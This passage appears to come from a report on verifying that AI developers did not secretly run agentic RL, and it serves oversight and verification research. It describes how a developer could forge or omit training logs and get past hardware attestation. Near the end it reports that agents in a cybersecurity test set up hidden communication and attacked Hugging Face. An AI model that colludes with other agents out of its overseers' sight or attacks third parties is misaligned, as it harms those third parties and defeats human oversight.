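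The recipient's independence matters because a friendly recipient could accept a replacement hash and discard the original. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter saying evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. If the developer also sent each hash to a second recipient with no such ties, a swapped hash would be easy to detect.

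### A false log kept in parallel

A developer can send every commitment on schedule even if the data behind them is invented. For example, a script could send hourly hashes of an imaginary fine-tuning run while most of the cluster runs agentic RL. This requires almost no resources, but the developer has no real checkpoints to produce when the draw selects an interval. If each hourly interval has a 4% chance of being selected, the chance that none is selected over 720 hours is far below one in a billion.

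Short runs need a higher sampling rate. The hypothetical fine-tuning run described earlier should take 5.8 hours on 256 GPUs, so it would have about six intervals. If the auditor selected each interval with a probability of 4%, there would be a 78% chance of selecting none. For a run that small, the auditor should select every interval or repeat the training.

A more careful developer would run both the declared training and the hidden training. Every opened interval would then pass, because the log would record a real run. The only extra cost would be the declared run. A decoy that occupied 256 GPUs for 30 days would use 184,320 GPU-hours, or about $369,000 at the assumed $2 an hour. The fine-tuning run would cost only $2,950, so a developer hiding RL would have good reason to declare a small run.

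The closing commitment exposes this if the developer deploys the RL-trained model, because the model's hash won't match the one committed at the end of the declared run. If the developer uses the model only internally, the auditor may never get to compare the hashes. A hidden run the size of DeepSWE's would still add about 9,200 GPU-hours to the 1,475 that the declared run needed, and the difference might show up in the scheduler's records, power readings or a cloud provider's invoice.

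In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) put a recorder inside the training program to make false entries harder to create. Their "witness" is a certificate, not an outside organisation that watches a log. At every update, the recorder hashes a compressed version of the weights, along with the data and the optimizer's state, and adds the result to a signed chain. It also re-runs randomly chosen updates. Training a two-billion-parameter model this way took at most 1.19 times as long as usual.

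The practical version of this system relies on disguised code that holds the signing secrets. Liu and Sharma assume that a trainer with full control of the software can't copy or imitate that code. This is a strong assumption about a large developer, and an even stronger one about a state. If the chip itself produced the signatures, the secrets would be harder for the trainer to get at.

### Runs left out altogether

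Omitting a run is easier than inventing one, because the developer only has to do the hidden training and sends no messages about it. A developer could send a perfect set of commitments for ten declared runs and still have hidden an eleventh. *SciCheck* deliberately allows undeclared runs, so scientists may explore freely and post a plan only for a run they want verified. That suits scientific publishing, but a developer could pass off an agentic RL run of under 200 GPU-hours as exploration.

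The developer can narrow the gap by committing to the scheduler's job list every hour along with its training logs. An RL job would then appear in the list without a matching plan, unless an administrator kept it out from the start. In that case, the scheduler would show machines as idle while power readings showed them in use. Inspecting the chips themselves, as Shavit proposes, would add another check.

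Hourly job lists would work best against a developer that decided to hide a run only after training, because an outsider would already hold the hashes. A developer that planned to hide the run from the start can prepare for the hourly messages by using a separate cluster or a second cloud provider.

Employees may be the best source on an unlisted training run, so the limits on what evaluators can learn from them matter more than access to any file. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who isn't on the list therefore couldn't discuss an unlisted run with Apollo without OpenAI's knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale,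 told the broadcaster that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

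## Signing training metrics on attested hardware

Attestation makes it harder for a developer to log invented numbers and commit to them on schedule. An attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software loaded on it. If the training program signs its own metrics, and an attestation identifies that exact program, an auditor can distinguish the program's log entries from the output of a script that draws random numbers.

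Companies built the underlying technology, confidential computing, to protect customers from whoever operates the machines. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that it lets customers process sensitive data on a public cloud. An audit instead tests the honesty of the customer, which is the developer. On an in-house cluster, the developer also operates the machines.

### How a program gets a trustworthy signature

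1. The manufacturer puts a private key in the chip. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, NVIDIA fuses the key into each GPU during manufacture and never exposes it to software.
2. The machine starts a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a protected area whose memory the processor encrypts so that the operator can't read or change it. The processor hashes the software as it loads. This hash is called a measurement.
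3. The auditor sends a fresh random number. The processor and the GPU each sign a report that includes it, so the developer can't reuse an old report.
4. The auditor checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the measurements with the expected values.
5. The training program creates a signing key inside the CVM and includes the public half in the processor's report. From then on, it signs every log entry.

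The auditor needs both reports. Intel recommends checking the processor and the GPU together, because a report from the GPU alone gives weaker assurance.

### One loss value, from the GPU to the log

The hypothetical fine-tuning run reaches step 2,001 with a loss of 1.8274. The table traces this number from the training data to the stored log.

| Point on the way | How a false value could enter | What would prevent or reveal it |
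|---|---|---|
| The program reads a batch of data | The data isn't the declared data | A signed hash of each batch, which the auditor compares with the declared data |
| The GPUs compute the loss | A counterfeit GPU or altered firmware returns another number | The GPU's report |
| Other machines add their share to the average | One of them runs different software | A separate attestation for every machine |
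| The value travels from the GPU to the processor | Someone changes it on the connection | Encryption with a tag that reveals any change |
| The program writes the entry | The code substitutes a number, or labels a reward as a loss | Inspection of the measured code |
| The program signs the entry | Someone logs in to the CVM and has it sign an invented entry | A measured system that allows no logins and loads no further code |
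| The entry leaves the CVM | Someone drops it, or repeats the run and keeps the version they prefer | A hash chain and commitments to an outsider |

Logins are the easiest of these to overlook. Engineers normally want to log in to a training machine to fix problems, and a developer could leave this access open in a system with a valid measurement. Anyone who logged in with full rights could use the signing key without stealing it.

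NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (2026), a draft internet standard for combined reports on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, cautions that a combined result reflects the machine's state only at the time the evidence was collected. It says later changes, such as plugging in another GPU, must be blocked. An auditor could ask for a new report with every hourly commitment, but should also check that the measured system refuses to load any further programs, or at least records them.

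### Reading the measured code

A measurement is a hash, which can show that a particular program loaded, but the auditor has to read the source code to learn what the program does. The auditor also has to build the program from that source and check that the hash matches, because the developer could otherwise supply the source code of a different, harmless program. Most of a training program is public libraries, which the auditor can check by comparing their hashes with those of the published releases. The auditor then has to read only the developer's own code.

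Attesting firmware and code does not by itself show that the training objective was the declared one. With TRL, for example, a measurement that covered the library but not the training script would be the same for a maths run and an agent run, so the measurement has to include the script and the settings.

Even then, the measured code may not contain the whole objective. OpenRLHF can fetch rewards from a remote address, in which case the measured code shows only that the program requested a score from another server. The agent can also run outside the training program, as Codex did in *AgentWorld*. An auditor could require a CVM that connects only to storage, the log and the other attested machines. That CVM could not use an outside reward server or sandbox, but it could still run a small environment in its own memory.

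Fine-tuning on transcripts from an RL-trained agent would also pass, and every measurement and signed loss would be accurate. The signed batch hashes would at least commit the developer to those transcripts, which the auditor could then ask to read. The program should also sign the hash of every checkpoint, to link the log to the released model.

### What NVIDIA's GPUs attest

NVIDIA says that attestation proves a GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results, including the GPU's model and unique identifier, the auditor's random number, whether secure boot is on, and whether the driver and startup firmware match NVIDIA's reference versions. These results identify the GPU and its low-level software but not the training program, which the auditor has to identify from the processor's report.

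*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how many GPUs one CVM can have. On Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, a CVM can have one GPU or all eight in a machine, but with eight, data travels between the GPUs unencrypted. On the newer Blackwell generation, a CVM can have up to eight GPUs with encrypted connections between them.

The protected mode also hides information that an auditor might want. It disables the GPU's performance counters and limits remote monitoring to basic data on the card's health. An auditor comparing telemetry with the log would have to rely more on power readings taken outside the CVM.

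### Training across many machines

The hypothetical 256-GPU run would need at least 32 CVMs. The auditor would have to attest each one and confirm that they exchanged data only with each other.

The exchange would also be slow. Large clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly, but NVIDIA (2025) lists it as unsupported in the protected mode. Data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends instead, as Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They measured the encrypted path between a CPU and a GPU at about 10 gigabytes per second, but did not test training across machines.

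A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each machine holds a full copy of the 70-billion-parameter model and exchanges gradients with the other 31 after every step. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients take up 140 gigabytes, or 17.5 for each of a machine's eight GPUs. The usual method of averaging them sends each GPU's share almost twice:

2 × (31/32) × 17.5 GB ≈ 34 GB

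At 10 gigabytes per second, the exchange takes 3.4 seconds, while a whole step of the declared run took only about two seconds. Some of the exchange could overlap with computation, but protected training on 32 such machines would probably be much slower than normal.

The developer could avoid the problem by fine-tuning on one machine. At H100 speeds, 1,475 GPU-hours on eight GPUs would take about 184 hours. A 13% slowdown, the figure Asad and Grunseid measured for a similar kind of training, would make that 208 hours, or just under nine days. Eight H100s don't have enough memory to train a model of this size in the ordinary way, but eight B200s, the Blackwell GPUs in that test, probably do, and they are faster. A developer willing to wait could therefore use current hardware to show how it fine-tuned a model.

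NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 processors. The declared run would still need four racks, but an agentic RL run the size of DeepSWE's, on 64 GPUs, would fit in one. In a June 2026 conference talk on NVIDIA's plans for protecting work across several machines, Nertney and Gilson (2026) said it was a challenge to attest dozens of chips as a single system and to bind the parts together firmly enough to prevent substitution. Without that binding, a genuine GPU in one place could answer the auditor's request on behalf of an unprotected GPU elsewhere.

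### The measured slowdown

Estimates of the overhead of protected training within one machine vary greatly. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, compared protected and normal training on the same eight B200s. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested up to four GPUs, each with its own copy of the model.

| Training run | Step time compared with normal | Measured by |
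|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit arithmetic | 1.13 times | Asad and Grunseid |
| 41-billion-parameter model, 8-bit arithmetic | 1.24 times | Asad and Grunseid |
| 43-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its weights for each token | 1.11 times | Asad and Grunseid |
| Average over several models, default settings, four GPUs | 8.68 times | Lee and colleagues |
| GPT-2-XL, default settings, four GPUs | 41.6 times | Lee and colleagues |
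| GPT-2-XL, larger transfers, four GPUs | 3.03 times | Lee and colleagues |

Most of the difference comes from communication between GPUs. In protected mode, GPUs calculate at nearly full speed, but they must encrypt and check the data they send each other. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the training software sent gradients in many small pieces, and each piece passed through several GPUs in turn. Sending fewer, larger pieces removed most of the delay. Since the two teams also divided the training among GPUs in different ways, the table doesn't show how much the hardware has improved.

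RL also has to generate rollouts. In NVIDIA's own test of text generation on eight-GPU B300 systems, protection cut output by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the workload. A developer could accept a loss that small, although NVIDIA advertises the result as up to 98% of normal performance.

### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

This method works only if the chips' signing keys stay secret. In 2025, academic researchers built inexpensive devices that sit between a server's processor and its memory modules. Because the memory encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same coded text, the researchers could recover secret keys by watching the traffic, including one that Intel servers use to sign attestation reports. A developer with such a key could sign a report for a CVM that never existed and pass off invented metrics as the output of a measured program. Intel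 and AMD replied that their protections are not meant to resist attacks with this kind of physical access.

NVIDIA's protected mode has a similar limit. Nertney and Mandakolathur say it should withstand "basic physical attacks", such as recording the traffic between processor and GPU, but they put sophisticated ones out of scope. Even if a GPU's own key is safe, an attestation that includes the GPU can be false if the processor's report is forged.

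That limit is reasonable for a cloud customer, who mainly fears other customers and dishonest staff. But a developer with its own cluster can open the servers. Attestation is therefore stronger evidence if the developer rents the machines, because the cloud provider controls access to them. It is weakest against a state, which could order the provider to cooperate or could pressure the chip's manufacturer.

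### Network taps and guarded buildings

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a system for rival states that does not depend on secrets in chips. The paper argues that states are unlikely to trust commercial manufacturers to withstand foreign governments, or even their own. It also points out that nobody has found a way to prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden changes.

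The system would work as follows:

1. Inspectors attach network taps to the developer's machines. A tap is a simple device that copies the traffic on a cable.
2. The taps hash the traffic and send signed hashes to the inspectors. The developer keeps the traffic itself on site.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random, and the developer has to produce the matching traffic.
4. The developer loads it into a set of isolated computers in a guarded room. These repeat the declared work, check that it explains the traffic, and release only an answer in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand.

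Several devices from different suppliers would calculate the same hashes and results, so neither side would have to trust a single computer. A mismatch would show that a device was faulty or compromised. Guards, cameras and random inspections would protect the cables and devices, and other sensors would monitor for radio or sound signals that might carry secrets out of the building.

If it worked, the system could show that a sample of the traffic on the monitored machines came from declared work. This is close to what an auditor would need to check a claim of "no agentic RL", because declared fine-tuning would not explain the traffic of an RL run. The system depends on repeatable GPU arithmetic, since the repeated work would have to match the original. It would not cover machines outside the monitored buildings.

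Cankaya aims for a system that costs less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, but has not measured the cost of a complete system. Because the parts could in principle come from existing products, Cankaya hopes the system can be installed within weeks or months. The design is still a draft. Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes in it and describes the paper's account of possible attackers as under-developed.

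### Zero-knowledge proofs of training steps

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing what went into it. A developer could use one to prove that a committed checkpoint and a committed batch of data produced the next checkpoint, while keeping all three secret. A verifier could check the proof without having to trust whoever ran the calculation.

Existing proof systems are far too slow for a large training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports an estimate that they would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, describes a system that takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 29 days, and this model is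 less than a fifth the size of the hypothetical model. These systems also replace the GPU's rounded arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one that took place.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a design in June 2026 that would prove only randomly chosen parts of a training run. The developer commits to the starting weights, data and model design before training. During the run, it also commits to the results of many intermediate calculations, and network taps record the traffic between machines. When the auditor picks a step, the developer repeats it on ordinary GPUs. The proof covers a sample of individual operations, such as multiplying one row of numbers by one column, and shows that each leads from one committed value to the next.

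The design partly depends on hardware, because it needs the taps to make sure that the committed values came from the real cluster. The paper describes network cards with attested software as an easier alternative, but one that would be weaker against attacks on the firmware or the supply chain.

The developer would spend an estimated $2 million to $10 million extra on a $100 million training run, not counting the computing needed to produce the proofs. Most of the extra cost is for making the GPUs' arithmetic repeatable. That part of the estimate comes from tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on one machine, so it may not hold for a large cluster. Some ways of dividing a model among GPUs would cost more until someone writes new software for them.

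Nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a usable proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 problems to solve first. The initial design covers only pretraining, and only for models that use all their weights for every token. It also can't monitor traffic between GPUs in the same machine, where a small RL run could do all its training. An auditor interested in agentic RL could at first use it to prove only how the base model was pretrained.

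### The Oxford findings on existing hardware

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's 2025 report on verification, Harack and colleagues find that states could already check some international agreements with the hardware they have. These include agreements to share chips or pool computing for a common project, although a state that gives chips away has to accept some risk of misuse.

But for rules about what happens inside data centres, such as a ban on agentic RL, the report's answer is "No" if states introduced them today and "Yes" after five years of serious effort. One way to verify such a ban would be to install simple, single-purpose devices in data centres and build a shared data centre, inspected by both sides, where they could check each other's records without exposing secrets. This resembles the MIRI design, which Cankaya hopes would take much less time.

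Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are more pessimistic about new hardware and estimate that custom verification chips will take six to ten years. The estimates may be compatible, since a simple device that copies and hashes network traffic should be easier to build and inspect than a new chip for AI training.

Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions. One is that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so verification would have to cover small sites as well as large ones. That assumption is hardly pessimistic for agentic RL, because some of the coding-agent runs described earlier needed only one machine.

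## What happened when courts and investigators asked for AI records

A court can order a developer to hand over its records and can penalise it for destroying them, so it can examine them without special hardware. Authors, artists and newspapers have sued several AI developers in the United States for copyright infringement, and judges in those cases have had to decide which records the developers must disclose.

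### How discovery works

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must give the other evidence on request. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the evidence must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the request must be proportional to the needs of the case. Lawyers can ask for documents, send written questions, or question people under oath in a deposition. They can also require a company to name a witness and prepare that person to answer on its behalf.

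Attorney-client privilege lets a party withhold confidential communications in which it sought or received legal advice. In the OpenAI litigation described below, a magistrate judge rules on disputes about evidence, and a district judge can set those rulings aside only if they are clearly wrong or contrary to law.

### When a log counts as evidence

A log that a lawyer obtains in discovery may still be inadmissible at trial. The hearsay rule generally excludes statements made outside court, such as an engineer's note reading "fine-tuning only, no RL", if a party offers them to prove that they are true.

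Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception to the hearsay rule for business records. The party offering a record has to show that someone with knowledge made it at or near the time of the event it describes, that the company kept it in the course of its regular business, and that making such records was a regular practice. The judge can still exclude the record if the other side shows that it is untrustworthy because of its source or how it was made.

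A developer needs this exception to use its engineers' notes as proof that it did not train an agent. An opponent who finds a note reading "agent RL run finished" can normally use it without the exception, because the hearsay rule doesn't exclude employees' statements about their work when they are used against their employer. Many courts hold that readings a machine records automatically are not hearsay, since no person made a statement.

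Records that a company prepares for a dispute are weaker evidence. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as an ordinary business record because its main use was in litigation. A loss curve that engineers checked every day is therefore stronger evidence than a summary the developer wrote for its auditor.

The party offering a log also has to show that it is authentic. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic system produces accurate results, so the party usually doesn't have to call a witness. An engineer might certify that an experiment tracker correctly stores the values it receives. This would not prove that training took place, because the same could be true of the tracker that recorded "jolly-haze-4", a run with no training.

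Under Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14), a technician can certify that a copy is identical to the original because their hashes match. The certificate doesn't show whether the original was edited before it was copied. It would still be accurate if someone had edited an MLflow database the day before the technician copied it.

With either certificate, the other side can still argue that the log is false, for example by pointing to impossible reward averages or a job record that doesn't match the log. If the judge admits the log anyway, the jury decides how much weight to give it.

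### When a log is missing

Rule 37(e) of the civil procedure rules covers lost electronic evidence. It applies if a party should have kept the evidence because of a lawsuit it faced or expected, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and can't restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order only the measures needed to repair the harm. To go further, by telling the jury to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable or by deciding the case against the party, the judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

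A developer that deletes an RL run's checkpoints on its normal schedule, with no reason to expect a lawsuit, hasn't broken this rule, but one that deletes them after receiving a complaint about the model probably has. A deleted run isn't lost if someone restores it from Weights & Biases within seven days. If a developer let its only copy of a log disappear when Neptune closed during a relevant lawsuit, it would have to explain why it hadn't exported the log.

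Intent is hard to prove when deletion has an ordinary explanation, such as the cost of storing checkpoints.

### Three orders on training data

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs wanted all of "English Colang", a dataset that OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. OpenAI offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more, which the plaintiffs said would not reveal every copied work. According to the law firm Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), the judge ordered OpenAI on 27 January 2025 to produce the complete dataset in its original form. The judge also kept its size and technical details secret and required a security protocol. This gave the plaintiffs' lawyers access to the data without making it public.

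*Kadrey v. Meta* relates more closely to how a developer trained a model, because the dispute was about data used after pretraining. *Public Version of Discovery Order at ECF No. 374* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) contains Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson's rulings of 8 January 2025 on the data behind Meta's Llama models.

| Data the plaintiffs wanted | Ruling | Reason |
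|---|---|---|
| Datasets used to train the models not to violate intellectual property | Meta must produce them | Fine-tuning is part of training, and the datasets might contain the plaintiffs' works |
| Fine-tuning data that a Meta witness had described | Meta must produce it if it served the same purpose, and must say within seven days whether it did | Nobody had shown what Meta used it for |
| Books in datasets for other safety topics, such as elections | Meta may withhold them | The plaintiffs' original request covered only efforts to prevent copyrighted output |
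| Other datasets meant to stop the models repeating their training data | Meta may withhold them | The request was too vague |
| Raw data from which Meta made these datasets | Meta may withhold it | Producing it would be out of proportion |

The witness's testimony left unclear whether the fine-tuning data contained the books or was only based on them. Hixson decided this uncertainty justified the first order, since the plaintiffs could not prove what was in datasets they had never seen. An auditor with similar grounds for suspecting RL could make the same argument.

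Hixson's refusal to order the raw data could be a problem if another judge followed his reasoning in a case about agentic RL. That judge might order the developer to produce the successful transcripts but not the failures. Meta had reported in a published paper that it set aside millions of outside examples and fine-tuned Llama 2 on a much smaller number of better ones. In rejection sampling, however, the examples set aside are the model's own failed attempts, which help to show that the developer selected for success.

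In the third order, in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the court denied a request by the plaintiffs, a group of artists, for every dataset that Midjourney had used to train its image generators. Midjourney had agreed to provide only data from LAION, an organisation that publishes large collections of links to images. The artists' copyright claims covered only works in the LAION datasets, and Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros held that they could not search the other datasets for evidence of claims they had not made (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets*, 27 June 2025).

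The artists also expected Midjourney to argue that their works were a tiny share of its data. Cisneros replied that the relevant question in copyright law is how much of each work Midjourney copied, not the work's share of the training data. She thought a written question about the size and sources of the other datasets might be enough, but said the artists could ask again if they could explain why the datasets' contents mattered.

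This limit matters for the declaration "no agentic RL", because an auditor can test it only by looking beyond the runs the developer has listed. If a plaintiff's complaint concerned one fine-tuning run, a court might refuse access to the records of all the others. A plaintiff who sued because a developer had falsely sold an agent as a tool would have a better argument for access, since any RL run on that model would be relevant.

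### The deleted book datasets

Authors suing OpenAI in New York learned that it had deleted two datasets, Books1 and Books2, before the plaintiffs could inspect them. According to the district judge's *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026), an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis in 2018, and OpenAI made the two datasets from them. It used both to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and deleted the datasets in mid-2022.

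In March 2024, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that it had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". The authors wanted to test this explanation. In January 2025, Michael Trinh, OpenAI's associate general counsel, testified for the company that lawyers had been involved in the decision, and OpenAI's counsel told him not to answer further questions about it. That June, OpenAI withdrew the 2024 letter and replaced it with a version that didn't mention non-use. It later said that all its reasons for the deletion were privileged.

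Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled on 24 November 2025 that OpenAI had given up privilege over its 2022 communications about the deletion. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, she found that OpenAI had made its position a "moving target" by revealing one reason for the deletion and then claiming that all its reasons were secret. OpenAI had also put its state of mind at issue by denying that it had infringed copyright wilfully. She rejected the authors' further argument that the communications had helped to commit or conceal a crime.

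Stein set aside her privilege ruling on 6 February 2026. He held that mentioning "non-use" did not waive the privilege because it revealed no legal advice. He found that OpenAI had consistently claimed privilege over its lawyers' advice, although he called one of its statements "inartful" and its instruction to Trinh at a second deposition improper. He also held that a company can deny acting wilfully without claiming that it acted in good faith. OpenAI had promised not to argue that it believed its conduct was lawful, and it would risk losing the privilege if it made that argument.

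OpenAI eventually recovered versions of both datasets and gave them to the authors, who say these versions are incomplete. The authors also learned roughly when OpenAI decided to delete the datasets and who took part in the decision. But OpenAI can keep its lawyers' advice on the deletion secret, and that advice might bear on whether it intended to destroy evidence.

Attorney-client privilege would likewise protect a developer's discussions with its lawyers before it deleted the logs of an RL run. The privilege covers communications, not facts, so the developer could not use it to hide that the run took place. The other side could normally also obtain an engineer's message to a colleague about a full disk.

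### The 20 million chat logs

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news publishers followed. They wanted records of ChatGPT conversations to find out how often it reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. Within days she refused to reconsider the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*.

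The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, with personal details removed, but then resisted handing over all of them. In a memorandum that December, OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosing so many private conversations was far out of proportion to the needs of the case. Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found that she had properly weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the logs.

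On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter against copied text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she put off deciding a request for sanctions, which are court penalties for misconduct in a case.

In a fuller request filed on 9 July, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) accuse OpenAI of destroying billions of conversations and hiding its ability to search the rest. They say OpenAI began an internal project called Giraffe in 2022, used it to look for copied text, and by June 2023 had collected 78 million conversations with personal details removed. They rely heavily on a second deposition of OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, but the public version blacks out much of his testimony, so outsiders can't compare it with the publishers' account.

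OpenAI immediately denied the accusations. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri called them "blatantly false" and said the publishers were trying to invade users' privacy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*. OpenAI filed its formal opposition in August. Moreno (2026), a legal reporter, writes that the company denied violating the order to keep logs or misrepresenting its ability to search them. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) adds that OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to avoid proving their case.

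The table separates what the publishers allege from what Wang had already said or ruled. Her remarks come mainly from the publishers' quotations of orders and hearings.

| Subject | Publishers' allegation | Wang's remarks or rulings | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted conversations | OpenAI deleted billions after the lawsuit began, and continued after the May 2025 order | She said in February 2026 that compliance with her order was still an issue | It did not violate the order |
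| Ability to search | OpenAI said it had no suitable tool, but had already run such searches | No ruling that OpenAI misled the court | It did not misrepresent its abilities; it had told the court that Giraffe answered a different question |
| The 20 million sample | OpenAI replaced a tenth of the chosen conversations because of deletions and errors | No ruling that OpenAI distorted the sample | The publishers mischaracterise events |
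| Redactions | OpenAI blacked out 19 billion items, then supplied a more readable version a week before the deadline for evidence | She called the first version "unusable" | It made the redactions "intentionally robust" |
| Monaco's first deposition | OpenAI sent an unprepared witness and obstructed questions | She found that objections had frustrated a fair examination and ordered a second deposition | The publishers object to routine practices |

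The publishers say that OpenAI replaced 10% of the sample, but their figures for deletions and processing errors add up to about 9%.

They ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat it as established that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying. They also want the jury to hear about these findings and OpenAI to pay their costs. They would have to prove intent to obtain the harshest measures under Rule 37(e), though they cite a 2025 appeals ruling that they need only show intent was more likely than not.

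The court had apparently not ruled on the request by late November 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that on 2 November the parties were also still waiting for a decision on whether the main claims needed a trial.

### Lessons for an auditor

Even if OpenAI is right on every disputed point, the case shows that an outsider may gain little from having the records. In May 2026, OpenAI told the publishers that the 78 million conversations they had demanded for months had been available to them since April 2025, on the machine where they inspected its training data. The publishers hadn't recognised the dataset, and they say OpenAI had continued to oppose producing it. An auditor who receives thousands of experiment logs should therefore ask for an index that links each file to a run and question someone who worked on those runs.

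OpenAI also told the publishers that it had no document explaining every field in its conversation logs. Training metrics could also be unexplained, and a field called "accuracy" may actually hold a reward.

An auditor should be equally careful when working on the developer's machines. The publishers had to search the training data in a secure room in San Francisco. In November 2024, they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the virtual machines. Whether or not this was an accident, an auditor should keep a copy of the search programs elsewhere and, if the security rules allow it, send hashes of the results out of the building each day.

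The publishers' requests also show that a court can remedy the loss of records, which a technical test cannot do. A statistical test or a missing hash may reveal that a record is gone, but neither can recover its contents. Under Rule 37(b), if a party disobeys an order about evidence, the judge may treat a disputed fact as established. In a case about agentic RL, if a developer deleted a run's records after a court had ordered it to keep them, the court could treat the run as agentic RL. An early order to preserve specific records would make this easier, because decisions the publishers cite allow penalties for disobedience even without bad faith.

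### From datasets to reward curves

The orders described here concern the data used to train models and the text the models produced. None required a developer to produce reward curves, checkpoints or a scheduler's job records, so they are only indirect evidence of how a court would treat such records.

A developer would have little basis for objecting to the production of training metrics on grounds of burden or privacy, because the metrics of a 250-step run fit in a small file and contain no users' conversations. It would have a stronger argument that its settings and reward functions are trade secrets. The *Tremblay* judge dealt with a similar concern by sealing technical details and restricting access, which suggests that trade secret claims would more often limit who could read the records than keep them out of a case. Checkpoints and full rollouts would be harder to obtain because they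 are large and more valuable to a competitor.

In the English case *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Getty accused Stability AI of copying its photographs in the United Kingdom to train an image generator. The claim depended partly on where the training took place, which job records and a cloud provider's invoices can help to show. Getty dropped the claim during the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the UK.

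Getty's difficulty shows why the burden of proof matters. A claimant in court normally has to prove that the training took place as alleged, and may fail if the records are missing. A regulator could instead require the developer to account for the computing it used, and treat any large unexplained amount as a breach.

Concern about missing evidence extends beyond copyright cases. Apple has sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used former Apple employees to obtain secret information. Schliep (2026), in *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*, reports that on 13 October a California judge ordered faster disclosure of some documents and called Apple's worries about preserving evidence "well-taken". The remark is not a finding that OpenAI destroyed anything.

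### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Outsiders have also read internal AI records without a court order. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then invited METR to examine what the agents had done.

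*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

They had two main sets of records. The first was a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents had created the board by writing to a shared store of software packages, so it was separate from OpenAI's own transcripts. The second was about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the reasoning they wrote before acting. These transcripts came from a test, but they resemble the rollouts of an agentic RL run.

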